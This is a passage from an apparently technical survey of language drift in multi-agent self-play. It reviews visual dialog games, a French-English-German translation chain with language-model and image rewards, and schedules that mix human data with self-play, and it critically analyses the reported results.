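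The agents quickly learned to play perfectly. They used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and in reply to X, 1 meant purple and 2 meant green. Any other assignment of meanings to symbols would have earned the same reward. When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the questions and gave each object its own symbol. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, an overlapping team, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), found that most languages invented in a similar game earned near-perfect rewards but were neither interpretable nor compositional (in a compositional language, the parts of a message have stable meanings that combine). The languages became more human-like only as the team restricted how the agents could communicate.

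#### With human dialogues

Compared with pretraining alone, self-play after pretraining raised the true image's rank among about 9,500 test photographs by more than three percentile points, or roughly 300 places. The supervised agents often fell into loops and gave evasive answers such as "I can't tell". After self-play, the answers were more detailed, and the questioner asked about things the answerer was good at recognising.

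People read the agents' dialogues and tried to pick the hidden photograph from 16. On average, they ranked it 3.70 for the supervised agents and 2.73 after self-play. Das and colleagues concluded that their agents had not deviated from English. The study is good evidence that the dialogues still informed human readers, but weaker evidence about the agents' English, because a reader can find the right photograph from a few correct words in a broken sentence.

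A second test used human questions, each with 100 candidate answers, and measured how highly the answerer ranked the human answer. Self-play improved the ranking only slightly. The best version left the questioner unchanged and trained the answerer on human answers and the image reward together. It ranked the human answer 0.7 places higher than the best published result had. This is an early multitask objective in which one task is training on human data.

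### The same agents with human partners

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the improvement would help people. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), a crowd worker took the questioner's place. The worker asked nine questions about a hidden photograph, then clicked on pictures in a pool until reaching the right one. Over 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the self-play answerer, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

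The team also measured the guesses that artificial questioners needed with each answerer:

| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Self-play answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised agent | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Self-play agent | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The table is evidence against attributing the lost improvement to a private code. Nearly all of the gain between agents came from the questioner. Replacing the supervised answerer with the self-play one made little or no difference, even when the questioner was an agent. The self-play questioner also did just as well with the supervised answerer as with the partner it had trained alongside. This small cross-play test shows no sign of a shared convention.

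People tested only the answerer, the half of the team that had hardly improved. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest pairing the questioner with human answerers in future work. Their result still shows that success between agents does not reliably predict success with people, but it does not show that the agents' words had changed meaning.

### Why the image reward leaves meaning open

The relabelling argument still applies to Das and colleagues' formula, even though a network that never changes computes y from the image. The words affect the reward only through ŷ, which the questioner computes with a network that is still learning. If both agents swap "red" and "blue" and the prediction network learns to read them the other way round, every reward stays the same. The caption remains in ordinary English, but this does little to prevent the swap, since the network can learn to read captions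 one way and answers another.

Training on human labels penalizes a speaker for swapping two words, even if its partner has learned the same swap. For a photograph labelled "dog", the loss is −ln p("dog" | image). A speaker that gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. If it swaps "dog" and "cat" and gives "dog" a probability of only 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6. The partner's response is not part of the formula, so it cannot reduce this loss. A separately trained retrieval model can anchor words to images for much the same reason, provided it stays unchanged while the agents learn.

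Labels have limits too. They constrain the speaker only when it names things, so their effect on the game depends on how much the naming task and the game share. They also don't determine which of several correct names the speaker should use. Both limits are consistent with the 47% that Lazaridou's team found.

#### Letting every part of the team adapt

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017) tested co-adaptation directly using GuessWhat?!, a game in which a questioner asks yes-or-no questions to find one object in a photograph. The answerer replies "yes", "no" or "n/a", and a separate guesser chooses the object. All three began with supervised training, and the team varied which ones kept learning during self-play.

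The agents found the object in 58.2% of games when only the questioner learned and in 82.9% when all three agents learned, close to the 84.4% that people achieve. But when human judges ranked the questions of five versions by clarity and relevance to the image, the fully joint version came last almost every time, with an average rank of 4.98, compared with 1.71 for the questioner that had learned alone. The joint version's questions repeated words and phrases, and its answerer often replied "n/a" when the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

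In the intermediate versions, training the questioner with the guesser gave 63.1% success, while training the answerer with the guesser gave 77.7%, up from 41.7% before self-play. The questioner had not changed in the latter version, so the improvement must have come from the answers and how the guesser interpreted them, and people tended to disagree with those answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the guesser learned to tolerate the shifting language and so rewarded it too highly. When they deleted repetitive questions before the guesser read them, success fell only to 81.3%, and the average rank of the questions improved to 3.53. This filter only checks for repetition, so it would not catch a fluent question whose meaning had changed.

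#### Freezing the answerer

Keeping one partner fixed does not prevent drift if another part of the team can adapt. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, trained an answerer on human questions and answers and then froze it. The questioner first learned to imitate single human questions, then learned to pick out an image from a small pool by asking several. With ordinary fine-tuning, its questions drifted badly from human language. Their perplexity under a model of human questions was 10.6, compared with 2.6 for a questioner of a slightly different design that had only imitated people.

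The weak point was the questioner's guessing network, which was still learning as the questioner's wording changed. A frozen answerer responds even to gibberish, as the fixed partner did in the negotiation game, and the guessing network can learn what those responses reveal.

Cogswell and colleagues reduced the drift by separating what to ask from how to ask it, much like the plan-based negotiators. A short discrete code represents what to ask, and a frozen component turns it into a question. Perplexity stayed at 2.6. When people supplied the answers, this questioner found the image 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the drifted one and 23% for one without training on the game. The drifted questioner did better with the automated answerer in the hardest test on ordinary photographs, which used nine images and nine rounds, finding the image 78% of the time compared with 53%. Freezing the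 component that writes the questions contributed little, and the pretraining method, which limited how much information the code could carry, probably mattered more.

### More partners and more varied questions

If drift comes from two agents adapting to each other, one remedy is to give each agent more partners. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) started from Das and colleagues' game, used the same kind of curriculum, and found that a single pair still diverged from English. In one example, the question was "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer was "you couldn't be late teens, his". Their agents differed in design from Das and colleagues', so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but the curriculum is evidently not a reliable safeguard against drift.

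In their alternative, one questioner talks to three answerers, or three questioners to one answerer. All the agents start from the supervised models, and each batch of photographs goes to a randomly chosen pair. The table shows how highly the answerer ranked the human answer among 100 candidates, as a mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the human answer always comes first. The other columns show the average rank, from 1 (best) to 4, that 61 people gave to dialogues about 102 photographs.

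| Training | Human-answer score | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only | 0.610 | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Self-play, one pair | 0.459 | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| Self-play, three answerers | 0.601 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Self-play, three questioners | 0.590 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

Adding partners restored almost everything self-play had damaged, and the agents were still better than supervised agents at finding the image in later rounds. The improvement in relevance matters most here because people judged the answers while looking at the photograph.

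The reward still permits any relabelling that all four agents share, but they are less likely to reach one, because a habit that only one partner understands is of little use with the other two. Part of the benefit may also arise because each of the three answerers plays only about a third of the games and so has less opportunity to move away from its supervised start. Since the partners begin as copies, they share the same mistakes and put no pressure on one another to correct them. Agarwal and colleagues did not test their agents in live games with people, or with partners from separate training runs.

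Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, tried to reduce repetition. They noticed that the questioner's internal state changed too little between rounds, which led it to repeat questions, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards larger changes. They also stopped the curriculum at four supervised rounds, so human dialogues continued to anchor the opening of each conversation.

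The number of different questions in ten rounds rose from 6.70 with Das and colleagues' method to 8.19. The average overlap between questions in a dialogue, on a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.41. Human judges found the dialogues significantly more fluent, consistent and detailed than those of either the earlier self-play agents or the supervised ones. The questions became somewhat less like human data, as the negative log-likelihood of human questions rose from 9.94 to 10.80. The answerer was not significantly better than the earlier one on human questions, although Murahari and colleagues had hoped that varied questions would improve it.

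A later comparison makes the gain look smaller. Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, found that Murahari's self-play agents still repeated at least one question word for word in 81% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the version without self-play and under 1% for people. A different model trained only on human dialogues repeated itself in 55%, came closer to human language on a combined measure of vocabulary and repetition, and was slightly better at finding the image. Across the models and games compared, this measure barely correlated with task success (below 0.15). The measure covers surface features, so it gives little information about whether the words were true of the picture.

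Large vision-language models, which process images and text together, now play similar games. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement*, Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues (2025) had two agents identify images through dialogue and fine-tuned the model on the successful games, which improved its performance on other visual tasks. Selecting successful games still favours whatever the partner happens to understand. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) rewards a speaker using a listener model that estimates where people look as they work out which object a description refers to. Its speakers' descriptions suited the context much better than those of speakers that learned from the game's outcome alone. Like a label, this reward depends on how people respond to words, though only through a model's estimate.

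## The translation game with language-model and image rewards

Images can help agents keep a word's human meaning only if the agents cannot retrain the model that connects words to images. Lee and colleagues added a model to self-play that matches English sentences to photographs, and kept it fixed while the agents learned. They also tested a reward for probable English, with and without the image reward, so their results give some idea of how much each reward contributes.

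### A chain of two translators

The speaker translates French into English, and the listener translates that English into German without seeing the French. The pair does well if the German is close to a human translation. Since the French is written by humans and the German is judged against human writing, only the English in between is free to change. The written reasoning that Sullivan and Koller study in large language models similarly comes between a given question and a graded answer.

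The team scored each message against the human English version of the same sentence. The two translators never saw these English sentences in training.

In the first stage, the agents learned separately from translated TED talks. On talks held back from training, the speaker scored 34.05 BLEU and the listener 21.94. Self-play used Multi30k, a collection of about 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in French, English and German. Captions are quite unlike talks, and on them the speaker's English scored 27.18 and the chain from French to German scored 16.30. The change makes the results a little harder to interpret, because self-play can lower the English score through drift but also raise it by teaching the speaker how captions usually sound.

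During self-play, the speaker samples an English message Ê for a French caption. Its reward is the log-probability that the listener then gives to the human German caption:

R = log p_B(De | Ê).

The speaker learns by REINFORCE. For each word it sampled, training increases

(R − R̄_t) · log p(word_t | earlier words, French),

where R̄_t is a learned prediction of the reward at that point in the sentence. A message makes its words more probable only if it earned more than predicted. A further term rewards entropy, which keeps the speaker trying different words. The listener meanwhile learns by cross-entropy to produce the human German from whatever English it receives.

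This is a joint listener, so the relabelling argument applies even though humans wrote the German. If the speaker writes "punk" whenever the French mentions a child, and the listener learns to translate "punk" as *Kind*, the German word for child, then R is as high as if both had used "child". This happened in one of the team's runs.

### Rewards for fluency and for matching the image

The language-model reward adds the log-probability of the message under a separate model of English:

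R_LM = log p_B(De | Ê) + β_LM · log p_LM(Ê).

The image reward adds a score for how well the message matches the photograph that the caption describes:

R_G = log p_B(De | Ê) + β_G · log p_G(Img | Ê).

The weights β set how much each addition counts, and the combined version uses both. Only the speaker's training changes.

The team trained four language models to see how much the choice of English text matters. Three were each trained on a single source: WikiText103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), MS COCO photo captions, or Flickr30k photo captions. The fourth was trained on all three. Each model scored whole sentences. Scoring word by word worked less well, perhaps because the frequent feedback on the speaker's English then influenced its training more than the feedback on its translation.

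A reward for probable English has a side effect, which a derivation by Lu and colleagues helps to explain. Let P be the speaker's distribution over messages and Q the language model's. Minimising KL(P‖Q) is the same as maximising

H(P) + E_P[log Q],

where H is entropy and E_P is an average over the speaker's own messages. The language-model reward supplies only the second term, which is highest when the speaker always sends the most probable sentence. Suppose people call the same person "man" 60% of the time and "guy" 40%. A speaker that does likewise earns 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.67 on average, while one that always says "man" earns ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The reward therefore favours common words beyond their share in human English. The separate entropy term in the training objective counteracts this, to an extent that depends on its weight.

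Increasing entropy does not fix the problem by itself. When Lu and colleagues used the full KL penalty in the same game, the agents scored worse on both German and English than with no penalty. When they removed the entropy term, the penalty improved both scores.

For the image reward, the team used VSE++, a method by Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*. It turns an image i and a caption c into vectors of length 1 and takes their inner product, s(i, c), as the measure of similarity. For each matching pair, training minimises

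ℓ(i, c) = max_c′ [α + s(i, c′) − s(i, c)]₊ + max_i′ [α + s(i′, c) − s(i, c)]₊.

Here, c′ and i′ run over the wrong captions and wrong images in the same batch, and [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero once the right partner outscores the closest wrong one by the margin α. With a margin of 0.2, a caption that scores 0.6 with its own image and 0.5 with the nearest wrong one has a loss of 0.1 from the i′ term. If the nearest wrong image scores 0.3, that loss is zero.

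Lee and colleagues write the image reward as a log-probability but also describe it as incorporating this ranking loss. Either way, a message gets a higher reward when it fits its own photograph better than it fits others, which breaks the symmetry behind the relabelling argument. Suppose the listener has learned both "child" and "punk" for *Kind*, and either word gives the human German a log-probability of −10. If the matcher gives the photograph a log-probability of −1 after "a child sitting on a rock" and −4 after "a punk sitting on a rock", then with β_G = 1 the rewards are −11 and −14. A language model would score the two sentences much closer together, since both are good English.

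The matcher makes mistakes, though. Faghri and colleagues tested a version whose image-recognition network stayed fixed, as it did in the translation game. Given a human caption and 1,000 MS COCO photographs, it ranked the right photograph first 43.6% of the time. A wrong word lowers the speaker's image reward only if it changes the matcher's similarity scores.

### The cap on message length

Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of its French source because the speaker, with no explicit incentive to end a sentence, tended to repeat the same token.

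Lu and colleagues reran the game with and without the cap. With the task reward alone, English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5 without the cap and to 23.41 with it. The cap prevented 60% of the loss, although it gives the agents no information about what English words mean. Image-retrieval accuracy, the researchers' measure of meaning, fell from 21.9% to 9.7% without the cap and to 18.9% with it. The cap hardly helped fluency, as the average negative log-likelihood of the messages under a language model rose from 2.49 before self-play to 5.33 without the cap and 5.04 with it.

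Lee and colleagues applied the cap in all their fine-tuning, so any gains attributed to the rewards below don't come merely from shortening messages to the length of the French.

### English and German scores

The table gives BLEU on the test captions. Scores for the agents that trained together are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the English score in brackets. Self-play without an added reward lowered the speaker's English BLEU by 14.80 points, and the third column shows the share of this loss that each reward prevented.

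| Reward added to the German score | English BLEU | English loss prevented | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 27.18 | | 16.30 |
| Speaker fixed, only the listener trained | 27.18 | | 22.37 |
| None | 12.38 (0.67) | 0% | 24.51 |
| Image | 14.20 (1.58) | 12% | 26.23 |
| WikiText model | 21.63 (1.25) | 63% | 26.88 |
| WikiText model and image | 23.65 (1.91) | 76% | 27.87 |
| MS COCO model | 25.05 (1.40) | 86% | 27.66 |
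| MS COCO model and image | 26.24 (0.28) | 94% | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k model | 24.85 (1.14) | 84% | 27.60 |
| Flickr30k model and image | 25.99 (1.62) | 92% | 27.82 |
| Model of all three texts | 23.60 (1.05) | 76% | 27.67 |
| Model of all three texts and image | 24.75 (0.40) | 84% | 28.08 |

Training the listener alone raised the German score by 6.1 points and left the speaker's English unchanged. When the speaker was trained too, the German score rose by only another 2.1 points, while the speaker's English drifted and its score fell by 14.8 points. Each reward added after that improved both scores. The best German score, 28.08, was not far below the 30.73 of a model of the same size that the team trained directly on French and German captions.

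One plausible reason the anchors helped with the task is that the listener begins with a fair command of English, so a speaker that stays close to English can use what the listener already understands. Lee and colleagues give a related explanation, that the added rewards confine the pair to a smaller and more stable set of possible codes.

Most of the recovered English came from the language model. The language-model reward alone restored 9.3 points with WikiText, the image reward alone restored 1.8, and the two together restored 11.3, close to their sum. The image reward added 2.0 points to the WikiText model and 1.1 or 1.2 to the models trained on other text. The subject of the training text mattered more than the images. Replacing Wikipedia articles with MS COCO captions raised the English score by 3.4 points, and the caption-trained model without images (25.05) scored higher than the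 WikiText model with images (23.65).

Lee and colleagues tried to show that more text could not replace images by training a language model on all three sources. Its agents still drifted further than those that also had the image reward, scoring 23.60 against 24.75. But the larger model was a weaker baseline than it looks, because agents trained with the MS COCO language model alone reached 25.05. The Wikipedia articles probably outweighed the captions in the combined text. The comparison supports adding images to any given language model, but it doesn't show that images do something well-chosen text cannot.

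The image reward's extra gain is probably real but small, although each setting had only three runs. The standard deviations imply that the gain is between 1.0 and 1.8 standard errors for each of the four language models, which would be unconvincing for any one model on its own. However, all four gains are positive, and their average is 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the runs are independent.

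The team's significance test gives too favourable an impression. The team found a difference for every language model at a threshold of p = 0.02, but compared sentences from only one trained model per setting, the run with the median German score. Such a test can show that two particular models write different English, but it provides little evidence about whether a new training run with images would beat a new one without them.

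### Evidence about what the words meant

Because BLEU compares wording, it may understate an improvement in meaning. Lee and colleagues therefore examined the words themselves.

Their clearest example is "punk". Of their development captions, 35 had "child" in the English reference, and for 15 of these one of the models wrote "punk" instead. In one case, its message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Fifteen cases can hardly be an accident, and no training text connected the two words, so the agents must have formed the habit during self-play.

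The listener could translate "punk" as *Kind* and still understand "child", so the agents had not exactly swapped two words. The listener lost almost nothing by giving "punk" a new meaning, because punks are presumably rare in captions and words rarely used in a task are easy to repurpose.

This model had trained on the German score alone. The team saw similar replacements to a lesser extent in models with the language-model reward, and none in models that also had the image reward. The theory predicts this pattern, but the team observed it by reading samples. They give a count for one word in one model and no comparable count for the others.

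Other samples suggest a different kind of failure, in which a fluency reward can make a speaker less informative because plainer sentences are usually more probable. The French for one photograph describes an old man in a black jacket. Without an added reward, the speaker began "a old teaching black watching" and then repeated "table", yet the listener recovered the man. With the language-model reward, the speaker wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly good English but omits the colour, and the German omitted it too. The speaker with both rewards kept "black jacket".

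A breakdown by part of speech supports this. For each word in the human English, the team checked whether the speaker produced that exact word, then compared the rates across parts of speech.

| Kind of word | No added reward | Language model | Language model and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Full stops | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Determiners such as "the" | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
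| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The language-model reward restored grammatical words but barely helped with nouns and verbs, and it lowered recall of adjectives. Adding the image reward improved recall of every kind of content word. This is the study's best evidence that the two rewards have different effects, and it shows why a gain of one or two BLEU points may matter more than it seems to.

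For adjectives, the image reward only undid the damage from the language-model reward. The table also omits the speaker's scores before self-play, so we can't tell what share of the lost words came back. Because the count requires an exact match, it treats "kid" as just as wrong as "punk" when the reference word is "child". The team made this count on the talks, although self-play had used captions. The improvement in verbs and adjectives is more impressive for that reason, since it carried over to sentences without pictures, but we don't know how large the effect was on the captions themselves.

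Message length does not explain the result, although longer messages are more likely to contain any given word. Lee and colleagues report the number of distinct tokens per sentence and the share of tokens that are distinct, which together imply about 24 tokens per message with the language-model reward and 21 with both rewards. The speaker trained with both, which they call grounded, produced more of the right words even though its messages were shorter.

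Word frequencies changed as the derivation from Lu and colleagues suggests. On the development captions, the human references contain 3,046 different tokens, and the speaker used 2,867 before self-play. Self-play without an added reward raised the speaker's count to 3,197, but the speaker repeated itself so much that only 65% of the tokens in a typical message were distinct, compared with 87% before. It also used the most common words too rarely, possibly because they help the listener least.

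With the language-model reward, the vocabulary shrank to 2,438 and the speaker overused common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in the text used for language modelling and rare in captions. Adding the image reward brought the vocabulary back only to 2,550, 11% below where it started, while the share of distinct tokens rose from 78% to 84%. Lee and colleagues conclude that combining the rewards kept word frequencies closest to the original. That is true of the overall distribution they plot, but much of the loss in variety remained.

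### Whether the matcher brought in English captions

The image reward teaches English words through captions as well as photographs, because the matcher has to learn from captions first. The team trained theirs on Flickr30k. *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016) describes the game's dataset as an extension of Flickr30k, in which every photograph already had five English descriptions. Professional translators translated one of the five into German without seeing the photograph. The French captions are also translations of English ones, according to *MULE* (2019), a paper on representing sentences from several languages together.

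The overlap is therefore almost complete. *Multilingual Multi-modal Embeddings for Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that the translated dataset has 29,000 training photographs. The usual division of Flickr30k, which Faghri and colleagues follow, holds back only 2,000 from training. If Lee and colleagues kept to it, the matcher that rewarded the speaker had learned from at least 27,000 of the photographs used in self-play, along with all five English captions of each. One of those captions was normally the sentence the speaker should have produced, which the translators never trained on.

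The image reward does bring in English from the same source, Flickr30k captions, so some of what looks like grounding could be practice in their vocabulary and style. This affects how to interpret the scores more than whether they are valid, because the reward is used only in training and the team measured BLEU on separate test captions. The image reward helped most with the WikiText model, which had not been trained on captions. That fits this explanation, although the difference is well within the noise.

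Familiar vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, because the image reward still added about 1.1 points to the Flickr30k language model, which had already learned from the same kind of captions. The matcher also learned which caption belongs to which photograph, information that a language model lacks. These pairings are paired human data in the sense introduced at the start, and they reach the speaker through a score instead of example sentences.

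On this view, the method is closer to supervised training on human English than its name suggests. A developer who has French and English captions for the same photographs could train the speaker directly to translate one into the other. The image reward is more useful when the French sentences have photographs but no translations, and a matcher can learn from other photographs with English captions. The team could have tested that case by training the matcher on MS COCO, as they did for one of the language models, but did not.

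### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers have reproduced the drift in this game, but they disagree about its size. In *Submission for #97*, GitHub user JACKHAHA363 (2019) reimplemented the version without added rewards and confirmed that the English deteriorated. Normalising the reward for length, which the original description had not mentioned, turned out to be essential. The new agents did somewhat better than the original agents trained without added rewards, but not as well as those trained with both added rewards.

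In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the English score fell by 6.0 points with the length cap, compared with 14.8 in the original study. They used a smooth approximation instead of REINFORCE, which may explain some of the difference. They also tried a language-model reward based on MS COCO captions and found, like the original team, that it reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

The largest disagreement comes from *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 workshop paper by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, including Kiela, one of the original authors. With REINFORCE and no added reward, the speaker's English BLEU score fell only from 32.6 to 30.0, while the German score rose from 18.0 to 30.3. Adding a lightly weighted language-model reward reduced the English loss from 2.6 points to 1.1, with almost no loss in German. The paper calculated BLEU differently, so its scores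 are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but this is unlikely to explain why English fell by 2.6 points rather than the earlier 14.8.

Noukhovitch and colleagues think the main reason is when training stops. In earlier experiments, the German score levelled off while the English kept getting worse, so additional training mostly produced drift. Lee and colleagues stopped early, but based only on the German score. Noukhovitch's team judged each method by the sum of the English and German scores, and chose learning rates so that this sum peaked at about the end of training. They also predicted the reward in a simpler way and prepared the text in a slightly different order.

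The 94% in the table is a share of a loss that depended heavily on how the team ran self-play, and a more careful procedure may leave much less loss to prevent. None of the three later attempts repeated the image reward, so nobody has shown what it would add for agents that drift by 2.6 points. Other researchers have used the game mainly to compare remedies for drift, including iterated learning and, in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, updates on human data during self-play.

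### What captioned photographs leave out

Each round of the game is a single message. The listener cannot ask what "punk" means or reveal a misunderstanding in its reply, and the speaker never has to keep its usage consistent over a conversation. The speaker also has no choice about what to tell the listener, because a good translation conveys everything in the source. An agent that describes a photograph so that someone can pick it out, by contrast, has to decide which details matter. Pragmatic drift often arises from such decisions, so the game gives it little chance to appear.

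Captions mostly describe things that a camera can record. A matcher can compare "red", "jacket" or "climbing" with an image, but an image offers little to compare with "promise", "unless" or "yesterday". An agent that negotiates or books flights depends on words like these. If it swapped "before" and "after", a photograph would rarely reveal the mistake. The recall figures from the talks show some benefit beyond captions, but they group words only by grammar, so they do not separate abstract nouns and verbs from concrete ones.

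No person had to act on the agents' English in any of these experiments. Lu and colleagues came nearest by having 22 people compare pairs of translations. When the judges could see the French, they preferred the speaker from before self-play to the one trained on the task reward alone in 75% of comparisons. When they saw only the English, they preferred it in 84%. People thus noticed the drift, but the test did not include a speaker trained with an image reward. A preference between two sentences also does not show whether a reader would have understood either correctly.

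Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the listener on English written by people. The listener that had trained with a drifting speaker translated human English better than one whose speaker had stayed fixed, so it had learned the speaker's habits without forgetting ordinary usage. This is useful for a system that only has to understand people, such as one that takes bookings. The same tolerance lets a speaker's errors go uncorrected during training, because when the listener can make sense of both "child" and "punk", nothing pushes the speaker toward the right word.

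Later work has returned to games in which agents have to pick out an image. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a pretrained multilingual model in such a game in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, using a KL penalty to keep its messages close to a fixed language model. They wanted to improve translation and measured it after further training on text, so their scores don't show how far the messages drifted during the game.

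## Schedules for mixing human data with self-play

Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update after every four self-play updates, while Das and colleagues phased out human dialogues. Neither team tested whether a different schedule would have worked better. Lowe and colleagues compared six schedules to find out how to make the most of a small amount of human data, which is slow and expensive to collect. They measured how well an agent understood the target language after training. Drift can reduce this understanding because a listener that has adapted to a drifting speaker may misunderstand people.

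### Supervised self-play and its six schedules

Lowe and colleagues coined the term supervised self-play, or S2P, for any method of learning a language that combines self-play updates with supervised updates on expert data. S2P needs a game that rewards the agents and lets at least one of them send messages, and a dataset of experts playing that game well in the target language. The definition does not specify the order or proportions of the two kinds of update.

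Mixing supervised and self-play updates narrows the set of acceptable languages, because the language must both fit the human examples and work in the game. A small set of human examples may leave out most of the vocabulary, and reward alone does not favour English over a version with its words relabelled.

| Schedule | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | Use self-play until the task score stops improving, then supervised updates until the listener stops improving on held-back human examples |
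| Supervision first | Run the same two phases in the opposite order |
| Random | At each step, make a supervised update with probability q and otherwise a self-play update |
| Alternating | Begin with supervised training, then repeat a block of self-play updates followed by a block of supervised ones |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | Do the same, but stop training the speaker after the initial supervised phase |
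| Alternating, speaker frozen at random | Do the same, but freeze the speaker only some of the time, with probability r |

The team set q to 0.75 and r to 0.5, and tried blocks of 30 to 50 self-play updates with up to 70 supervised updates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had used the random schedule to mix image naming with their reference game. The idea of freezing came from the negotiation study, although Lewis and colleagues froze a whole partner, which both spoke and listened. A permanently frozen speaker did poorly in self-play, so the team added the last schedule as a compromise.

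The schedules were tested on two games. In object reconstruction, the speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and describes it in six words. The listener has to recover all six values. The artificial target language has 60 words, one for each value of each property. A million objects are possible, so the agents have to learn what individual words mean rather than memorise objects. Performance was measured by how many examples of the language the agents needed to reach 95% accuracy on new objects.

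The other game uses photographs with English captions. The speaker describes a target image in at most 15 words, and the listener picks it out from ten images. The vocabulary contained only 100 words, and the team discarded captions with more than 30% of their words outside it, so the English is very rudimentary. The measure for this game is the listener's accuracy on new images when its partner is an expert speaker of English.

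Both games test only the listener. Noukhovitch and colleagues found in the translation game that a listener can learn its partner's habits and still understand ordinary English. A good score therefore doesn't show that the speaker's messages stayed English.

### Why the human examples should come first

In each game, the team varied how many human examples the agents used before self-play and kept the rest for afterwards. Using all of them before self-play gave the best results. In the object game, S2P needed at least 17 examples before self-play to do better than supervised training alone.

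Many researchers had been letting agents invent a language from scratch, hoping to translate it into a human one later. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons why inventing the language first wastes human data.

Inventing a language is hard. If the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener may as well ignore them, and then the speaker gains nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Human examples help agents escape it by giving them a code that already partly works. The team relied on earlier research for this point and did not run a new experiment.

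Invented languages also differ from human ones, even when they work well. The team trained two populations of 50 agents on the image game, one with 1,000 captions before self-play and the other with 10,000, then trained a single student to imitate each population. Both students could play with unfamiliar agents from their own population, but the student from the 10,000-caption population did significantly better with an English speaker. The experiment compares two amounts of supervision, so it supports the claim about invented languages only indirectly. It confirms that an agent's success with other trained agents is little evidence that it can communicate in English.

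The remaining reason has the most direct evidence. The team simulated agents that could invent languages with exactly the right structure by generating 50 copies of the target language with the words reassigned and the word order shuffled. A student that learned from these copies and then from the target language needed about three times as many target-language examples as a student that had learned from 50 S2P agents.

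A smaller version of the object game helps explain why. It has one property with ten values, ten words to name them, and human examples for only four of the words. Agents that see these examples first begin self-play with the correct meanings for four words, and self-play assigns the other words to the remaining values. Agents that begin with self-play develop a complete code in which most words have the wrong value. Supervised updates then correct the four words but leave the others unchanged. Suppose the agents use one word for red and another for blue, and the human examples show that the first word means blue. After the correction, both words mean blue and no word means red, so the code no longer works.

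Starting with supervision produces a working code that may differ from the human one. With four of the ten words settled, there are 720 ways to match the other six to the remaining values. All of them earn full reward, but only one is the target language. To learn the other six words correctly, the agents need either more human examples or some regularity they can extend from the words they already know.

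### Going back to the human examples

Agents should train on all the human examples first, but they still need them afterwards. In the image game, one supervised phase followed only by self-play did much worse than the schedules that kept returning to the captions. Those schedules differed little from one another. Freezing the speaker slightly improved the listener's accuracy with the English speaker and made training converge faster, which Lowe and colleagues attribute to less drift during each block of self-play. They caution that the ranking might differ in another domain.

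With the alternating schedule, the agents did worse on human language after most blocks of self-play. The next supervised block reversed the decline, and performance rose over training as a whole. Final performance was better than with supervised training alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions.

Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In their view, self-play moves the agents away from the particular captions they have seen, and supervision then brings them back to a language that fits the captions and also works in the game. Training should therefore end with a supervised block, because stopping just after self-play would usually leave the agents at a low point in performance.

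When the team separately trained 50 S2P agents with 10,000 captions each, the agents often disagreed about the same image and did slightly better with their own partners than with others. Some private conventions had evidently remained after the supervised updates. A student that imitated all 50 agents did much better than a single agent, and a majority vote among the 50 did better still. Combining agents probably removes habits peculiar to one pair, though it can't remove those that all the agents share.

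*Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) notes that agents in earlier work drifted noticeably despite supervision on human data, while still succeeding at their task. Its own speakers learned with a changing population of partners and scored better at captioning and translation than pretrained models that used the same amount of human language.

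### Supervised self-play against iterated learning

Lu and colleagues tested S2P in the translation game, where only the English between the French and the German is free to change. They did not alternate between blocks of updates, but added the two losses together at every step:

L = L_task + λ · L_human.

L_task is the loss on the German translation, L_human is the cross-entropy on the translated talks from the first stage, and λ sets the weight of the human data. The talks are quite different from the captions used in the game, and this difference matters later in training.

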